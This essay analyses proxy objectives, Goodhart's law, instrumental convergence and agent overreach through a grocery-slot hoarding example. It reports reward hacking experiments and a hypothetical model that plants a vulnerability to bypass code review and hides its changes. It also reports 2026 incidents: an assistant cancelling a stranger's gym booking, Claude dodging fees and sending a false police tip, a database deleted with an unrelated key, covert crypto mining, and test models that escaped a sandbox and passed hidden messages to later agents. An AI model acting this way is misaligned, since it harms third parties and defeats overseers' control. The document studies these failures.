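An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it still ranks the options correctly. Likewise, an agent that overestimated every grocery bill by two dollars would order the same groceries from the same shop. An error does damage when it favours the wrong options. Ignoring the neighbours causes an error of zero for Plan A and $1,990 for Plan B, so it inflates the score of Plan B, which should have been ruled out.

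The size of the rare, large errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong form. The discrepancy is small for nearly every way of ordering groceries, but Plan B is a rare case in which it is very large.

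*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also accounts for the agent's capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the designer specifies that proxy with an astronomical number of bits of information. The paper also proves that an imperfect proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. For example, "lowest price" works well as a proxy for a shopping script that can hold only one slot. The catastrophe result is less worrying if many of the bits can come from what a model has learned from human writing and the model uses that knowledge when it ranks plans.

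### Experiments on learned rewards

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, so researchers can use it to test Goodhart's law. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy models. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

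One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. It peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at *d* = α/β all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their other method, reinforcement learning, produced a similar rise and fall.

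Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one. That seems to count against the idea that more capable systems exploit proxies more, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart.

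The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports the problem in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished answers. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the last. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly taken the proxy as given instead of examining how much optimisation a particular amount of preference data can support.

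True quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes theoretical work in which it can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The paper also reports a case where a prompt change raised a score for how well a model's rationales matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had mimicked the expected wording and was no better at identifying defects.

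*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that scored surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average, and many reached the maximum length. This looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law, since the extra optimisation achieved nothing but did no great damage. The experiment used a superficial proxy on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often developers choose one by accident.

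In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and in *Better Call Reward*, the quality of an answer suffers, and no bystander is involved. They are good evidence that optimisation can make a proxy diverge from its goal, but we can't infer from them how much an agent will harm people who were never part of the task.

### When the reward covers too much

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small error in a weight can matter when it puts weight on something that should have none, though the calculation with 1/39,800 might suggest otherwise. People often approve of a step because of what it leads to. Common methods of learning rewards assume that they approve of the step for its own sake, so the learned reward gives weight to the means as well as the end.

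The example has three states. The agent normally waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. It can move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and from there to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward mistakenly assigns +1 to the intermediate state. Under the learned reward, repeating the full cycle yields about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever yields 1. The agent stays there, and the person's true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

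Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in their example if the reward for the goal is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this small example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a low-reward step towards it is easy to repeat. As a real case, they cite a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The agent's learned reward function favoured climbing, and it stayed on the top rung.

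A grocery agent could go wrong in the same way if it learned from a user who approved each time it secured a slot. Suppose the learned reward is ten cents per reservation, and the agent can reserve and release slots all evening. After 180 reservations, its reward totals $18.00, more than the $17.90 for a delivery that would end the errand. The user gets no groceries, and the neighbours see slots appear and vanish. Adding every conceivable harm to the objective would prevent Plan B, but it would not correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing.

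### Taxes and incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a version of the zero-weight problem. A factory that dirties its neighbours' air leaves the damage out of its accounts because it doesn't have to pay for it. In the early twentieth century, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities by the amount of harm they cause. Suppose the city charged $10 for every slot that a customer reserves and then wastes. Plan B would cost the user an extra $1,990, and the agent's score for it would fall to −1,972.05, the same figure we get by adding up dollars across everyone. The tax gives the neighbours' loss a weight of exactly one without any change to the agent. A charge of slightly more than a fortieth of a cent per slot would be enough to change the agent's choice in this case. Unlike better instructions from the user, the tax would work even if the user didn't care about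 the neighbours.

But a tax has the same problem as a longer objective, because somebody has to notice a harm before anyone can tax it. It also affects the agent only through money. If the user asked for the earliest possible delivery and didn't mention cost, the agent would give the tax no weight, just as it gives the neighbours none. And an agent that does minimise cost has a reason to look for ways around the tax, such as reserving slots through other people's accounts.

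Effort is another difference. Reserving 200 slots by hand might take a person ten minutes, and hardly anyone would work that long to save five cents. Laziness prevents many petty harms that no tax or law covers, and software removes most of that protection.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare AI objectives to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). *Consequences of Misaligned AI* explains that contracts can't specify what should happen in every situation because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause is expensive. Designers of AI objectives face similar obstacles, including their own errors, values that are hard to measure, and the cost of engineering. On this view, incomplete objectives are normal and need to be managed, and law and economics have experience in doing so.

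The parallel with contracts is weaker for things the instructions leave out. A human shopper told to spend as little as possible also knows about manners and shop rules, and knows that a neighbour might get angry. A court can read unwritten terms into a contract after a dispute. An agent that maximises a fixed formula gives no weight to anything the formula omits, though a language model with instructions in plain English may do better. But even a complete contract would cover only what the user and the agent owe each other, and not the effects on the 199 households.

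## Bounded tasks: whether a small goal can call for a large action

A bounded task is one that an agent can finish, such as a single delivery. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, an agent with such a task doesn't always gain by taking more, so it is harder to see why it would do anything enormous for one bag of groceries. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. Some large-scale plan scores slightly better than the ordinary one.
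2. The agent can find that plan and carry it out.
3. The plan's costs to other people cost the agent nothing.
4. Nothing else in the agent's motivation counts against the plan.
5. Nothing outside the agent stops it.

If all five conditions are true, the agent carries out the large plan. Plan B meets them by assumption, so the dispute is about how often they all hold at once outside the example.

### A finished task can still score higher

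A task can have an end without having a highest possible score. The groceries either arrive or they don't, but they can arrive for five cents less, as in Plan B, or with slightly more certainty. Suppose an ordinary order of groceries worth $60 has a 99.9% chance of arriving, and the user pays whether or not it does. The agent could place backup orders at a dozen other shops and cancel them free of charge when the first van turns up. If this raises the chance to 99.99%, the extra 0.09 percentage points are worth 5.4 cents. That is about as much as the discount in Plan B, but it makes a dozen shops pack food that nobody wants. Raising the chance further to 99.999% would add about half a cent, and the agent could go on like this without ever reaching certainty.

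Going from 99.9% reliability to certainty is worth only six cents, so the agent would never pay more than that for it. This limits what the agent pays, but not what the other shops lose.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. It would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them. This isn't quite a bounded task, because "as long as possible" sets no end time, whereas a grocery order is over by the end of the evening.

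The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar point about Russell's coffee robot. He wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself and you can turn it off. That is a real difference from the open-ended cases, but it doesn't help people harmed before the task ends, such as the 199 households.

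### Large actions usually cost more than a few cents

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun against fears of an AI takeover, doubted that drastic plans score better. He argued that killing people is a risky way to fetch coffee because people retaliate. He compared such a plan to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with *X* = 642 and *Y* = −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely solution. Russell replied, correctly, that switching off the human is optimal in the model he had defined, but Zador's objection still matters if the world rarely resembles that model.

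The objection is surprisingly strong against Plan B. The agent gains five cents by reserving 199 extra slots, so the plan is worthwhile only if each extra reservation costs less than about a fortieth of a cent. The computing would probably cost more than that if a language model had to read a web page for each one. If the shop also cancels the order of any customer it catches hoarding slots, and the user then gets nothing and pays nothing, Plan B is worse than Plan A once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.28%.

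A tiny gain therefore makes the harm more outrageous, but it also means that almost any cost, risk or scruple will make the agent return to Plan A. The argument holds mainly where the agent doesn't count its own costs. If the user pays a flat subscription, for instance, the AI company pays for the computing, and that cost may never enter the agent's score.

A drastic plan also has to beat every alternative, not just doing nothing, and there may be a better plan that harms nobody. Arbital's entry points out that you could get to San Francisco by paying its writer $20,000 for a plane ticket, but a $400 ticket from someone else is probably a better choice. Similarly, Plan B would be pointless if the shop offered a six-cent voucher that it wouldn't combine with other discounts.

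### Instrumental convergence as a theorem

If the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, large plans should score better fairly often, because more money, more computers or more delivery slots would help at least a little with most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled the thesis mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use resources and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks a strategy that maximizes this sum.

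A "cheap lunch", in their terms, is a way of acting in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. A "free lunch" needs no resources to begin with. Now suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

- If the region offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
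- If those resources make possible something better than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- An agent that does care about the region, but by at most Δ*u*, still takes resources from it when they bring a gain of more than Δ*u* elsewhere.

In the grocery case, the region is the rest of the district, and its slots are a free lunch because reserving them costs nothing. The gain is $0.05. If the agent gives the neighbours' loss a weight *w*, then Δ*u* is 1,990*w*, which equals the gain at the same threshold as before, *w* = 1/39,800. The theorem generalizes this arithmetic.

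The Bit Universe example shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the size of its goal. Each region is a string of *m* bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit anywhere to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit. Suppose there is a region the agent doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one.

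A bounded task is more like a universe in which only one zero is left to flip. The agent then needs one unit of energy, so it destroys one bit and has no reason either to destroy or to spare the rest. The model predicts that the agent will strip everything only if its goal is large, or if a small goal happens to need many resources, as the five-cent discount needs all 200 slots.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject the hope that a powerful agent would leave people alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. An agent that can always use more will take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, unless taking Earth's uses up more than it yields. It is more reasonable to hope that an agent with a bounded task would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model is more or less omniscient, and that the model may have little bearing on which plans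 a limited algorithm would find.

### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but not the conclusions that people draw from it. Money can be useful for many goals without an agent pursuing it at everyone else's expense. Thorstad, a philosopher, would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. The theorems about indifferent agents don't address this, and Thorstad finds them unsurprising because agents readily destroy things they care little about when doing so is useful, as people do when they grind coffee beans.

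In the Bit Universe, someone has to set how much weight the agent gives the region where people live, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect designers to set it low. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this by noting that an agent that weights the region highly would still turn as many of the region's bits as it could into 1s, whatever the inhabitants wanted. But this answer assumes that the designers made the agent care about the wrong feature of the region, which the theorems don't prove.

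Thorstad also suggests simple repairs, such as multiplying the value of each plan by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. Plan B isn't a catastrophe, so for groceries the test would have to be whether people find the plan acceptable. If Plan A were certain to pass, the agent would choose Plan B only if it were more than 99.72% sure that people would accept Plan B. An agent with any knowledge of neighbours would not be that sure. Developers would still have to get a trained system to apply the repair reliably.

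In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a later theorem: for most ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the possible states of the world, an agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. Shutdown leaves it with none, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad's counterexample replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most such agents would do at least as well by going there. Either agents really would go, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they wouldn't, and counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

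### Whether an agent would look for a drastic plan

An agent will only find a better plan if it looks for one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a goal may apply only at a small scale. Suppose you want a coffee, and ordering ten would make you 1% more likely to get one. You might decide against ordering ten to save money, but you might also never consider it, because your goal is to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of getting one. If putting a cup on a table somehow required world peace, you would give up on the cup. Ngo attributes this to how thinking works rather than to safe values, since concepts come with a context and it is clear when that context has changed dramatically.

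On this view, we can't assume that developers give an AI a goal it will pursue by any means. If they reward a system for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it may learn to solve problems by any means or only by thinking about them. Both fit the training equally well. Ngo is unsure which is more likely by default, although the narrower version seems more natural for a task like solving one particular problem. A possible objection is that humans launched rockets even though nobody trained them to.

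The grocery user's request contains a superlative, "the lowest price", but a human shopper would take it to mean the lowest price among ordinary ways of shopping. Plan B would never occur to that shopper, so they would not need to compare it with other options and reject it.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without seizing every opportunity to do so. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. Grace's examples range from a simple thermostat that adjusts the heat, to a cleverer one that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. By contrast, a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a house without ever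 searching for a strange new way to do it.

Short deadlines help as well. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. A grocery order has a similar deadline. This rules out plans that take months, but not Plan B, which takes only an evening.

Grace also doubts that customers would want relentless maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But Grace concedes that the market would probably still favour more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some side effects fall on others. With the grocery agent, for example, the buyer gets the saving while the neighbours bear the loss.

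The language-model agents of 2026 fall somewhere between Grace's reflexes and a maximiser. They learn from a large record of what people ordinarily do, but developers also train them to complete tasks, which rewards any method that works. The Australian assistant that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist went beyond the ordinary ways of booking a class. Ngo and Grace show that a small goal need not lead an agent to seek drastic plans, but how often it does depends on the agent's training.

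### Whether a clever agent would see that the plan is absurd

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers the idea of a superintelligence carrying out an obviously absurd plan incoherent. The title refers to a machine that must maximise human pleasure and does so by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Such a machine would know that its information is uncertain and its reasoning fallible, yet the story works only if it replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip is a mistake. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and expects a truly intelligent system to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

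I think this is the weakest of the well-known objections when the agent has an explicit formula.

 

Plan B contains no error of reasoning, since the discount and the saving are real. If the programmers protest that they wanted something else, the agent learns that they wrote the wrong objective. But an agent that ranks plans by that objective has no reason to change course unless the objective mentions what they wanted. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, gives a similar reply. He says the machine has only its code, without the ghost people imagine reading that code over and interpreting it kindly. An instruction to "do what I mean" is also code, and programmers can get it wrong.

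Loosemore's view of how AI would develop is better supported. Loosemore contrasts logical systems, which calculate the best route to an explicit goal, with systems in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision, as in human minds and, to a large extent, neural networks. Loosemore expected the second kind to take far more context into account. Today's language models are neural networks, and they respond to a great deal of context. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a language model given an instruction in plain English than to an agent that maximises a price formula.

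### Whether designers would add safeguards

LeCun's main objection in the 2019 debate was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to have no way of adding terms later. He compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. In the grocery case, a suitable safeguard term would lower the agent's score to reflect the neighbours' loss.

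Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun had pointed out that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook corrected the objective, as LeCun would expect, but only after using the wrong one at that scale.

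Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. Any designer would forbid a coffee robot from killing, but few would think to forbid a shopping agent from reserving slots it doesn't need. LeCun's argument is stronger for catastrophes that everyone fears than for small harms that nobody has thought of.

*Fetch The Coffee!* gives a stronger version of LeCun's argument. A general-purpose assistant has to work out for itself that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills or travel via Timbuktu, and that a downloaded photograph of a cup doesn't count. It would be odd for an assistant that understands all this to conclude that killing someone on the way is fine. General intelligence might therefore bring some safeguards with it. One reply in the discussion below the post is that such an assistant's real objective would be to satisfy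 requests. It could fetch coffee perfectly well and still pursue that objective in a terrible way, for example by breeding creatures whose requests are easy to satisfy.

The behavior of language models has confirmed part of this improved version. Gemini inferred that an owner would want to keep a house of cards without needing a specific rule about it.

### Knowing what people want and optimising for it

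Dragan worries less about what a model knows than about what developers train it to optimise, as the hacked restaurant booking illustrated. Another of Dragan's examples is a model that writes changes to a company's software. Because reviewers miss subtle faults, the model learns the goal of getting changes deployed, whether or not they are what people want. Later, someone temporarily gives it wider permissions to run an experiment. Planting a vulnerability that lets it bypass review is then the best way to get many changes deployed, even if the model knows that nobody wants this.

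Such knowledge can even make matters worse, because a model that knows people would object to endless software changes, and pursues them anyway, has a reason to hide them. If it mistakenly believed people wanted the changes, it would have no such reason, and people would get plenty of chances to correct it. The obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and make that the goal. Dragan finds this promising but not yet dependable, because models can reverse their answers when the wording changes.

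Loosemore and LeCun therefore have the stronger argument about knowledge. A current language model can easily explain why nobody should block 200 delivery slots to save five cents. Dragan's reply establishes that knowing this isn't enough, but not that the knowledge has no effect. Developers also reward considerate answers, and some of a model's knowledge about people does influence its actions. Even a very small influence would be enough to outweigh a gain of five cents. The remaining worry is that this influence may not be stable. The same model might account for the neighbours when a prompt leads it to explain its plan, but not when it is working through a list of steps.

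### Whether anything outside would stop it

LeCun also relied on checks outside the agent. He argued that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He expected that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time if it had similar computing resources. Grace adds that people get most of their power from shared knowledge, tools and institutions rather than individual intelligence, so an AI's power may depend heavily on what society lets it do.

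These objections are serious for stories in which a household robot overpowers humanity, but they matter less for a shopping agent, which already has an account, a payment card and permission to use both. A limit of two slots per customer would stop Plan B, but the shop would impose one only if it foresaw the problem or noticed it afterwards. Larger plans meet more resistance, so the argument is most plausible for actions that are big enough to hurt people but too small for anyone to have prepared for them.

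### Which premises are conceptual

Reasoning alone can show that a finished task may leave room for a higher score, that an agent that gives no weight to a harm will accept any amount of it for any gain, and that the five premises together lead to the drastic action. None of the critics refutes these claims.

Whether a large plan is still worthwhile after its costs and risks depends on shops, prices and computing, and whether an agent finds such a plan depends on its capabilities and training. If the agent follows a written formula, anyone can read off the weight it gives to other people's losses. With a language model, researchers have to infer that weight, and any habits or scruples that might restrain the model, from what it does when a small saving would hurt someone. Researchers can learn only from experience how well shops, users and laws would catch harmful actions that the agent's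 own motivation doesn't prevent.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, makes a similar complaint about the 2019 exchange in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thinks the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objective, then debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it.

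## Overreach: acting beyond what the instruction authorised

Overreach is action beyond what the principal's instruction authorised, whether or not it does harm. Most people would say the agent in Plan B went too far. One could argue that it only did as it was told, since the user asked for the lowest price and reserving a delivery slot is an ordinary part of ordering groceries.

Overreach and harmful side effects often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose the agent books one slot at the normal price, and the van stops in a narrow street and holds up a dozen cars. The delay harms the drivers and is no part of the user's goal, so it is a harmful side effect. It isn't overreach, because anyone who orders a delivery accepts that a van must stop somewhere. Now suppose the agent corrects a misspelt street name in the user's shop account. This is overreach because nobody asked for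 the correction, but as a side effect it is harmless. An agent that read the user's private messages to find the code for the front gate would overreach without changing anything.

Overreach that seems harmless still matters, because the agent may be wrong about what is harmless. For example, if the agent corrects an odd spelling in the user's address, the next payment might fail because the address no longer matches the one at the user's bank.

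### What a principal permits without saying so

Courts dealt with incomplete instructions long before programmers did. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai explain that an agent's actual authority comes from what the principal says and implies. Implied authority covers whatever the agent "reasonably understands" it needs to do to carry out the task.

In their example, you ask an agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. You don't name a delivery company, so the agent may choose a $95 service over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds the authority you gave and may have to pay the extra $50.

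Under this test, the grocery agent has implied authority to compare shops, pick an evening and reserve a slot. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably read "the lowest price" as permission to reserve the other 199 slots, even though the booking page makes this possible. Plan B is therefore overreach as well as a harmful side effect, at least for a user who would be appalled by it.

A user who doesn't care about the neighbours could explicitly authorise Plan B, and it would then no longer be overreach against the user. Riedl and Desai note that a principal's authority never overrides the law, but hoarding slots for an evening may well be legal.

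The usual remedy also fits Plan B badly. An agent who overspends owes the principal the difference, but the grocery user has gained five cents and has nothing to claim. Human agents behave partly because they risk financial or even criminal penalties, which a software agent doesn't face.

### Duties to third parties

Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected third parties. Its usual model includes only an agent and whoever sets the objective, while agency law also covers the people the agent deals with. If an agent exceeds its authority and a seller loses money as a result, the seller can sue the agent. If an agent hides that it works for someone else, the seller can hold the agent to the contract as though it were the buyer. Rules like these stop a principal from taking the benefits of a deal while disowning the costs.

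In the grocery case, the third party is the shop. Disclosure would help the shop a good deal, because it could refuse most of the 200 reservations if it knew one customer was behind them all. Riedl and Desai describe a similar problem with bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant is left with an empty table.

The 199 households are in a weaker position. They never dealt with the agent, so rules about disclosure and authority give them no claim of their own. They would have to rely on another branch of law or on the shop for protection.

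Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic that existing checks in online shopping will catch many of an agent's accidental mistakes, since sites require a login and proof of payment, and banks can reverse a charge. But they see a gap where an agent can make promises before it has to identify itself or pay. Plan B depends on that gap, because reservations are free until checkout.

### What developers' rules require

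AI companies now publish rules on how their models should behave, and these partly serve the purpose that implied authority serves for human agents. OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model minimises harm partly by accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social norms. A model that followed either value would choose Plan A.

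The Spec ranks its rules by who may change them. Only OpenAI can change a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. The move may make little difference, because users could already authorise many side effects. It matters most when a user doesn't care about the neighbours, because that user can now switch off the rule that most directly protects the neighbours. The Spec's root-level limits would still apply, but a spoiled evening is probably too minor for them to cover.

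OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If models decided for themselves which instructions were good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf. OpenAI therefore leaves such choices to users, which means that other people depend partly on the user's goodwill.

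Two other additions concern scope. Under the first, a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. Under the second, a new root-level rule, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this rule mentions only side effects. He has a point, because when a model breaks into a real company during a hacking test, the break-in is the task, not a side effect.

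Scope is often unclear even in small jobs. OpenAI (2025) discussed side effects using the request "clean up my desktop", which leaves open whether the model may delete anything. Rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 relies less on rules and more on character. It says Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, including by staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorised, and by not harming third parties on a principal's behalf. The second standard applies to Plan B even if the user approves of it. For long tasks that Claude carries out alone, the constitution warns against convenient conclusions that would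 let the task go ahead, such as that the situation isn't real. It says that reporting that the task can't be done is better than getting around a safeguard.

Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement would stop an agent from breaking into a booking system, but it is less clear that it would stop Plan B, because the shop has no rule against reserving 200 slots.

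### A place in a gym class

The Melbourne gym case became public in August 2026. According to Axios, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant exploited a weakness in the booking system to reserve places for him months further ahead than customers could normally book. The waitlist request came later, and the assistant could remove the stranger from the waitlist because the system let one customer cancel another's reservation. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, names the software as OpenClaw, which also ran the agent that ordered too much garlic.

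Both actions were overreach. The man had no right to book months ahead or cancel a stranger's place, so he could not have authorised his assistant to do either.

This is still the closest match to the grocery case, with the important difference that the request itself already disadvantaged others, since one person can't move up a waitlist unless somebody else leaves it or moves down. The man presumably wanted his assistant to watch for a cancellation or ask the staff, but it caused a cancellation instead.

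Weak security also contributed, as this booking system lacked the checks that Riedl and Desai expected to catch an errant agent. A careful human customer might have found the same flaw, but few people would look for one to attend a fitness class.

### Forms, fees and a false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several less dramatic cases. During tests and internal work, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also got around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

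Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports one of these cases, from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so investigators probably lost little time on it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These cases came to light because Anthropic published them, and they resemble the grocery case in different ways. An agent that avoids a fee saves a little at an outsider's expense, but the outsider loses roughly what the agent saves. With the false tip, the gain was at most some progress on a task, while detectives who took it seriously could have lost days. Test design is part of the explanation, because the models had live access to real websites during evaluations, but it doesn't explain the cases from ordinary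 internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live website access for its internal evaluations.

### A deleted database and a mining program

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly. The agent was doing routine work on a test copy of the company's system when it had a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. To do this, it used an access key from a file unrelated to its task.

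The agent overreached by deleting data that nobody had asked it to delete. It wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test copy, so it was not trading a small gain for someone else's large loss. Even an agent that cared only about its user would have had every reason to avoid the deletion, because it harmed the company itself, which noticed immediately, as well as the outside car-rental businesses that relied on the data. Error is the best explanation, and weak security made the damage worse because one key could delete both the data and its backups.

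A research team linked to Alibaba was training ROME, a coding agent, on software tasks when a firewall raised an alarm about traffic from the team's servers. The team found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no task had called for either.

ROME's mining is clear overreach, but it is the worst fit for the grocery pattern. The developers paid for the diverted computing, so the known harm fell on the agent's own principals. The mining did nothing for the assigned tasks, whereas Plan B does get the groceries for less. ROME's developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and repeats those that lead to reward. The case is closer to the idea that computing power and money are useful for many goals, though one episode doesn't establish that ROME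 was pursuing them for that reason.

### Models that left their test environment

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models were taking CyberGym, which tests how well models can find weaknesses in software. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

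According to Axios, OpenAI said at a security conference in August that the agents had spent weeks exploiting its testing infrastructure and had found a way to leave messages there for later agents. They used the messages to share passwords and attack methods. Researchers dealing with a server outage wiped the messages without knowing they existed. Within two days, the agents had found another way to communicate, which eventually helped them reach Hugging Face.

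The test asked the models to attack software, but not OpenAI's infrastructure or another company's. The models harmed an outsider, presumably to get a better test result, which is broadly similar to the grocery case. But a test that rewards models for persistence in breaking into things is a poor guide to what they will do on a shopping errand. Poor monitoring also allowed the behaviour to continue for weeks. The test's incentives and the poor monitoring don't fully explain the behaviour, because the environment was supposed to be sealed and the models had to break out of it.

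| Incident | What the agent stood to gain | Who bore the harm | Fit with the grocery case |
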